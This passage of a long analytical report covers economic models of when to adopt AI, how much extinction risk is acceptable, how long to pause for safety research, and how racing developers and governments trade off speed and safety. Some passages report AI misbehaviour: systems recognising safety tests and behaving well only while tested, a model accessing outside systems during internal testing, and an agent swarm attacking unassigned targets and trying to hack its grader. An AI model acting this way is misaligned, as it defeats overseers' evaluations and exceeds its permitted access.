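Translators should adopt AI immediately, banks should wait one year, and grid operators should wait three. The damage figures include the lasting harm of being unable to switch back to the old system. If a grid operator could switch back within days, so that an attack cost only $90 billion, the expected damage in the first year would be $9 billion, and it too should adopt AI immediately.

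Companies that bear only part of the damage would adopt AI too early. A grid operator that paid for a tenth of the damage would expect to lose $5 billion in the first year, less than its $10 billion gain. A single tax on all uses of AI would only partly solve this. To stop banks from adopting too early, the tax would have to exceed $8.5 billion, which would also deter translators, who gain only $5 billion. Restricting the riskiest sectors first works better, provided the regulator can tell which they are. The EU's list of high-risk uses is an attempt to do this, though it imposes duties on those uses rather than delaying them.

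Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, if the damage from misuse is large and grows with the technology's power.

A year without incidents is reassuring only if people were using AI in conditions where problems would have appeared. If every sector waited to deploy AI, there would be no attacks and no new information. Problems with AI in translation might also reveal little about its risks in power grids, so a regulator might need small supervised trials in the risky sectors themselves. The approach works only for harms that society would survive, which excludes extinction.

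### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is well known for earlier work on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today might reasonably accept a very high risk of extinction to create it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

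The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

**(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40**

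This is true whenever the chance of extinction is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Bostrom's later calculations often discount future years by 3% a year, and his formulas then give a limit of 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 72%. It would fall to 61% with his allowance for most people valuing an additional year less when they already have many. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

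Putting his lifespans into Jones's second model makes it easier to see why the two men's results differ so much.

| Assumptions | Highest extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, faster-diminishing utility | 5% |
| Jones: the same, with lifespans doubled | 29% |
| Jones: the same, with Bostrom's 1,400 years | 50% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% |
| Bostrom: 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |

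The two models roughly agree under similar assumptions about lifespan and discounting. Most of the gap between 5% and 97% comes from the assumed medical breakthrough and how much people care about distant years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. That is about as much risk as wealth alone could justify, or more, in the version where the value of extra wealth diminishes faster, but it is well below the limits for radically longer lives. For someone who accepts the researchers' estimate, whether the risk is justified therefore depends on whether they believe AI will bring the medical benefits.

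### How long to wait for safety research

Never launching is an extreme alternative, since society could instead launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year:

**risk after t years = starting risk × (1 − yearly safety progress)^t**

Waiting has a price, because people die before they can benefit. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds, in his model, to one person in 40 dying each year, or 2.5%. If the risk is low, waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as research lowers it by more than about 2.5 percentage points a year. If the risk is high, a smaller improvement is enough, because those who die while waiting lose only a poor chance of a long life. Without discounting, his formula gives these waiting times:

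| Starting risk | Safety progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits occur when the danger is high and safety research makes slow or moderate progress. Rapid progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch. When progress is very slow, waiting often reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. This is why the table shows immediate launch as the best choice at a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year.

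If one discounts the future at 3% a year, however, the best wait is about 29 years. Discounting reduces the value of the later centuries that a successful launch would bring, but not the weight given to the danger of dying immediately. Bostrom presents discounting as a moderate adjustment that rarely leads to very long delays, but in this case it reverses the advice.

The model's death rate is also too high for short delays. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year, which would be about 205 million deaths worldwide. The actual figure is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly across ages, whereas most deaths are among old people, who are a minority of the population. At the actual death rate, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers a small risk by about 0.7 percentage points. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress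 a year, the best wait would be several years instead of eight months. The difference would shrink over a longer delay, as today's population aged.

### A pause just before launch

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of everything they need but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing at its design, and could use it to help with the work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns.

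Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. If research halves it in the first year, the reduction of 10 percentage points far outweighs the harm from the delay. If a second year cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, the reduction is slightly too small to justify the wait in Bostrom's model, so the system should launch after one year. At the actual death rate, the second year would also be worth waiting for, but a third year that cut the risk from 8% to 7.6% would not.

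In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. Building the system faster can even be worthwhile, because it brings this productive period sooner. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what people discover during it. In a further version, developers run safety tests and decide after each one whether to launch. For example, a system might be equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, with the same chance of failing each test as of causing a catastrophe. Before any test, the average risk is 42.5%. One pass lowers it to 18% and two passes lower it to 8%, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. The tests help only if a failure would actually stop the launch, just as any delay has option value only if what people learn could change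 the decision.

The tests in Bostrom's model may be more informative than real ones, because the model leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Some current AI systems already show signs of recognising tests. If a dangerous system could reliably recognise tests and behave well during them, repeated passes would provide very little reassurance.

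The case for waiting also depends on other developments. If nearly finished systems helped people make biological weapons or started a war, each month of waiting would be more dangerous. If an anti-ageing treatment arrived first, far fewer people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and society could then spend 50 years on safety research with fewer deaths than ten years of waiting would bring today.

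He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. Research may move to secret or military programmes, or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But strong competition may leave little lead to use. His main calculations, like Jones's, treat society as a single decision-maker and mostly leave out this rivalry.

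### Future people and consent

All of Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations is not counted. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this choice especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

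Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the recommended wait. For example, people alive today might be willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In that case, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the undiscounted formula gives a wait of nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the chance of extinction at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

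Critics on an internet forum raised similar objections, and Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments also plan for climate change and nuclear waste, and they can give future people less weight while still caring whether there are any.

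Concern for family is a partial exception to the narrow focus. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, who has many years to lose. Bostrom answers that a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent, so these preferences roughly cancel out. But his answer covers only relatives who are already alive, and doesn't account for parents who want their family to continue or people who would hate to see human culture end.

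Häggström also objects that most people would reject the bargain. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Such people might be wrong about what is good for them, but he regards acting on that assumption as extreme paternalism. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

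The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient decides about an operation on their own body, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Bostrom's analysis shows that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier date, but this doesn't show that they or anyone else have agreed to the risk.

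In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of extinction could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Critics noted that the simple comparison would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years without a launch. Almost nobody would consider that an acceptable policy, so life expectancy cannot be the only test.

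Bostrom says his models do not support any particular policy by themselves. Häggström, who dreads the paper reaching policymakers, thinks its stated focus on existing people gives Bostrom a kind of deniability, by letting him tell critics that the recommendations are only the results of a calculation and not his own. The worry about policymakers is fair, but it does not make the calculations wrong.

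### The uncertain medical benefit

The forgone benefit of never launching also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. Bostrom's 97% limit assumes 40 more years and no major medical breakthrough from other sources. If people alive today had a 10% chance of getting the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, they could expect 176 years on average, and the limit would fall to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%.

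Such a breakthrough might come from ordinary research or from specialised AI tools that are much less dangerous than a superintelligence. Some critics add cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He calculates what would happen if death rates fell sharply before launch, but doesn't estimate how likely this is, so it doesn't affect his main results. He also thinks less advanced AI would be slow to reduce deaths, because new treatments need clinical trials and must then reach billions of people.

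A superintelligence would face some of the same obstacles. It might design a treatment quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and pay for it. If only a tenth of the population received it, the average person could expect to live another 176 years after a successful launch, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 77%. Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion but thinks the prospects for radical life extension are excellent if people build a superintelligence that shares human aims.

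The comparison also assumes that death is the worst outcome. Critics suggest that a superintelligence, or a small group that controlled it, might keep people alive in terrible conditions. If a failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would be 49%. Bostrom adjusts in the other direction, because a superintelligence with harmful aims might not kill everybody. Nobody knows which correction is larger.

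### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Society can also reduce the danger directly by paying for safety work. Jones uses the usual value of a statistical life, $10 million. If everyone faces a 1% chance of death from AI, removing that risk is worth 1% of this value, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is about 6% of GDP a year. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, Jones said that a 1% risk was enough to justify economically large action, even for someone who did not believe disaster was likely.

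He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but the comparison shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk smaller than 1%.

However, the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which spending may not be able to do. In his main example, Jones assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, would achieve half of that reduction. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk the most, would return only about 41 cents each.

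Jones nevertheless concludes that the best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. That totals about $134,000 per person, which is more than removing the entire risk is worth. His March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the cost of safety work in decades of income, which makes the benefit look about ten times too large. The same problem affects his 10 million simulations, in which the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of cases. Correcting it would lower the average and increase the share of cases in which the best amount is zero.

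The basic argument still holds, because the right amount to spend depends on how well safety work succeeds. With the other assumptions in his example unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.5%, which is below the median in the survey of AI researchers. It could also be worthwhile at 1% if the first projects were a few times more productive than he assumes, which seems plausible for a young field that may still have many cheap experiments to run. His main example also gives no value to future generations, and including them would justify more spending.

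Break-even analysis calculates how well a programme would have to work to justify its cost, rather than estimating how well it will work. RAND published a report on using this method for AI risks in October 2025. In March 2026, a RAND study applied it to a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy, safe and secure, using a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

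If such a programme cost $10 billion and each life were valued at $10 million, it would break even by preventing 1,000 expected deaths. For a danger that would kill all 340 million Americans, that means lowering the probability by about 0.0003 percentage points. With the productivity that Jones assumes, the programme would achieve about 40% of that reduction. It could also break even without affecting extinction risk, for example by preventing $1 billion a year of fraud, accidents and outages for ten years.

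A programme can fall short of even a low break-even point. If researchers spent $10 billion on tests that developers ignored, the benefit would be close to zero. But the calculation lets sceptics and supporters debate more specific questions than the probability of extinction, such as which failures the research would prevent, how often those failures happen now, and whether companies would use the results.

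## How competition changes the pace of safety measures

Several companies are developing frontier models at once, and one that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. A developer that makes its system safer bears a "safety tax" of extra money, time or lost performance, which rivals avoid if they skip the work.

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B compete for a market worth $200 million in profit. Each can test its model fully or cut testing short to release sooner. If both make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one cuts testing, it gets $150 million and the other gets $50 million. Each developer that cuts testing also creates a 10% chance of an accident that would cost A and B $300 million each, because the public would lose trust in AI. This adds an expected loss of $30 million for each of them.

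| Profit, $ million | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 100, B 100 | A 20, B 120 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 120, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Developer A earns $20 million more by cutting testing, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut testing, and each earns $40 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Developers are in a race to the bottom when each cuts safety effort because its rivals might release first.

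Testing would be the better choice for both developers if skipping tests carried a fine of more than $20 million, or if testing brought in more than $20 million in extra sales from customers who prefer a tested product. Without either, the developers would still test if an accident cost each of them more than $500 million. The table leaves out harm to the public, which the developers might ignore even if they cooperated.

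### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

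Two other quantities affect the result. The maximum skill, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, then

**chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)**

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The number of teams matters because a team's own recklessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

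The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the second team, so the risk is highest when the race is close. For example, a leader that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

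More teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If teams know only their own skill and μ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages are not forecasts, since the model leaves out customers, courts and second chances, and few companies would consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. The risk depends heavily on enmity. With five teams, μ at 2 and no knowledge of skill, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The finding about knowledge is also hard to turn into policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement, and a regulator cannot supervise progress that companies hide.

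### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now or test it for a period first. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe product after one period of harm. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps most of the market later. The two products may share flaws because companies build their systems in similar ways.

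The examples below apply the paper's formulas to two sets of invented figures. A safe product earns $100 million per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs $100 million in liability. The two products are either both safe or both unsafe.

| | Large advantage from being first | Small advantage from being first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the products are unsafe | 55% | 60% |
| Chance that a test detects an unsafe product | 100% | 80% |
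| Early firm's later share of the market | 80% | 60% |
| Profit each if both wait ($ million) | 22.5 | 9.2 |
| Profit each if both release now | 17.5 | 10 |
| Profit from releasing now while the other waits | 26 | 4 |
| Profit from waiting while the other releases now | 9 | 16 |

If releasing first brings a large advantage, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. If the advantage is small, each does better by waiting and letting its rival find out, at the rival's expense, whether the technology is safe. Both would still earn slightly more if both released.

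If the products' flaws were independent in the first case, the outcome would depend on what each firm expected the other to do. Both would wait if each trusted the other to wait, and both would release if each feared the other would release first.

Unsafe products are so common in these examples because liability equals only one period's profit. If liability were nine times as large, the race in the first column would occur when the chance of an unsafe product was between 10% and 13%.

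Choi and colleagues call the second column "insufficient entry", meaning too little entry to maximize the firms' combined profit. But by their formulas, society would be better off in this example if both firms waited, provided that the harm from an unsafe product was at least 5% greater than the benefit of a safe one in a period. Free-riding could therefore protect the public from a very dangerous product, but it could also needlessly delay a fairly harmless one.

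They recommend reducing the advantage of being first, for example by supporting open-weight models, and using direct regulation where that is not enough. Supporting open-weight models conflicts with an assumption in their analysis, because a firm cannot withdraw an unsafe model once others have downloaded it.

### Fewer firms, or better-funded ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed amount of resources is split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

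When enough firms are competing to build AGI, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if it goes well, but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $600 billion. The expected gain to the winner is $80 billion and the expected loss to each firm is $120 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if three rivals will continue anyway, a fourth firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of $120 billion. By staying in, it gets a one-in-four chance at the $80 billion expected gain, which is worth $20 billion. This assumes that its departure wouldn't make the race safer.

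Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below a certain threshold, because the firms spend more on safety as well as speed, but more likely when the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few developers. A regulator would have difficulty locating the threshold because it depends on the size of the prize and the danger, which nobody can measure.

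Merging companies looks attractive in this model, but outside it, customers would probably pay more and one company would have more control over a powerful technology. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, describes a less drastic option, in which a publicly supported project puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private firms to be more cautious. The model also suggests that a firm might benefit from promising to go slowly, because its rivals should slow down too, but only if they believe the promise.

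### When a weak rule is worse than none

Rules can reduce the pressure to cut corners, but they can also change who does the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for settings such as hospitals. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, when PYMNTS covered it in *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

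The developer and the specialist can both pay to make the product safer, and the developer decides first how much to contribute. Without a rule, the developer does some of the work because customers pay more for a safer product. If a rule requires only the specialist to reach a minimum level of safety, the developer can stop contributing and let the specialist make up the difference.

The following results come from the study's formulas, with revenue split equally. Safety and profit are in arbitrary units.

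| Minimum required | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

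The two weak rules reduce safety because they require less than the companies were already providing. In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to contribute. A minimum slightly above 0.50 raises safety. In the study's own example, the minimum is 0.49 and the companies can renegotiate their shares of the revenue, but final safety is still 0.49.

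In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without any rule. Each would have liked to promise extra safety work in return for the other's, but neither could trust the other to do it. The law makes both promises enforceable. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as they also do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

In the study, a weak rule can be worse than none when it applies only to the specialist. A rule for the developer alone slightly improved safety in the main illustration, so the headline that weak rules are worse than none is too broad. The result is also purely theoretical. A real developer sells the same model to thousands of specialists and directly to the public, so it might lose more by neglecting safety than one dealing with a single specialist.

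The EU AI Act imposes duties on both general-purpose developers and companies that sell high-risk products, the combination Laufer and colleagues favour. The 2026 postponement left only the developers' duties in force for now, so it did not create the dangerous case. But the two sets of duties cover different risks, and a developer could meet its own while leaving problems such as biased hiring decisions to the company selling the product.

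"Weak" can also mean politically modest. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but considers lighter rules because they may be easier to pass. Whether such rules cause the harm the study describes depends on which companies they cover and what those companies would have done anyway.

### What companies promise about their rivals

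Two leading developers have tied their safety policies to what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

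The conditions make this much narrower than permission to copy a reckless competitor. But the least careful developer can still influence everyone else's standards, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions.

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive had said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

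Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the stronger, industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause instead allows weaker requirements if a rival is careless. Under both policies, a company's safeguards depend on what it can find out about its competitors.

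Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. This could happen, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise to pause before finding out how rivals would respond to a pause.

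The original pledge may never have been very firm. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

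Anthropic's new policy drops the company's earlier promise to stop, but commits it to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The policy also adds public risk reports, some with outside review. The change shows that competition can weaken a promise to stop, the most expensive kind of safety measure.

Companies have also slowed down without a competitor doing so first. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the following month.

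These decisions fit a race in which another accident would badly harm the company itself, but not a simple race in which cutting corners is always an advantage. OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and it lost few sales by shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI has since said in a 2026 statement on AI policy that it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards. The statement also calls for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

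### Do recruits and customers reward safety?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure leads others to copy it. He doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

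The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that loses several for the same reason will notice. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no figures. Candidates may give a flattering reason for accepting a job they want for its pay or interesting work, and Amodei runs a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. A better test would be to record candidates' reasons before they choose an employer, then check whether the companies that lost them changed their practices more than others did.

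The spread of written safety policies is stronger evidence. GovAI reports that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A voluntary practice can give legislators something to copy, even if it attracts no customers. This is partly a success for regulation, though, since the laws apply to companies whether or not they benefit commercially from complying.

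The safety measures that spread were mostly cheap compared with a long pause. A company can publish a framework and test its models without giving up much revenue. In the table at the start of this section, full testing is the better choice only if the improvement in reputation is worth more than $20 million. A better reputation might easily make up for the cost of a report, but not for the loss of most of the market.

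Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But he now wants legislation to control the pace of development, so he evidently does not expect the race to the top to be enough by itself.

### The race with China

Governments face a similar argument, that if the United States restricts its AI companies, China will overtake it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The next month OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the country would lose the AI race without it. The House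 of Representatives passed the ban in May, but it did not become law.

The argument continued in July 2026, when the Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* accused Anthropic of damaging America's position by inviting government intervention, and cited the export controls as evidence.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that removing safeguards makes a country safer.

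On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a few months gained by deregulation are worth little. But supporters of deregulation can use the same figures, because when the gap is small, even a short delay could put China ahead. The disagreement is about whether a brief lead could be decisive. A lead of a few months would matter little for chatbots, but might matter a lot if the leading country could use its AI to build much better AI or to attack its rival's computers.

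Whether Abiri's second objection holds depends on the rule. He argues that clear requirements reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. Reporting and testing requirements cost a frontier developer little compared with developing a model. Mandatory approval can cost much more, as the 1962 drug laws did. Many AI rules also barely affect the race. For example, Illinois's ban on AI therapists and New York's restrictions on robotaxis do not slow the training of frontier models.

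His third objection is the strongest, because some dangers remain even for the country that wins. If an American company releases a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, being ahead of China will not protect Americans from it. Thieves could also steal a poorly secured model and give a rival the lead, so security requirements can help a country win. This argument supports particular safeguards, but it does not show that every rule improves national security. If one country paused for a long time, the other might still use that time to get ahead.

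In *The Suicide Region*, Tan examines why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development despite acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. The option value of waiting would normally favour delay, but a government may invest early if it fears that a rival will develop AGI first.

That fear may be easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that comparison. Suppose that A and B in the first table are governments, and that each would lose 600 in an accident instead of 300. If one cuts testing, it creates a 10% chance of an accident. If the other then cuts testing too, the chance rises only to 15%, because the two systems share many dangers.

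| Payoff | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 100, B 100 | A −10, B 90 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 90, B −10 | A 10, B 10 |

Now each government prefers to test its models as long as the other does, and cuts testing only if it expects the other to cut it. They can keep an agreement without fines, but each needs a reliable way to check that the other is following it. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but not to verify that the other is testing its models.

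## Waiting periods and the proposal to pace the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for "pacing" AI that automates AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants it to be much slower. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own case for slowing down.

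### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Using them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show dangerous behaviour, so researchers can now study it directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spend it on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals they intend).

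Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies needed to slow down as well as invest in safety. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

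The other development was the July break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the system grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every developer to treat the incident as if its own agents had caused it, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

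Amodei still opposes a pause. In the November essay, he calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would need to help, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

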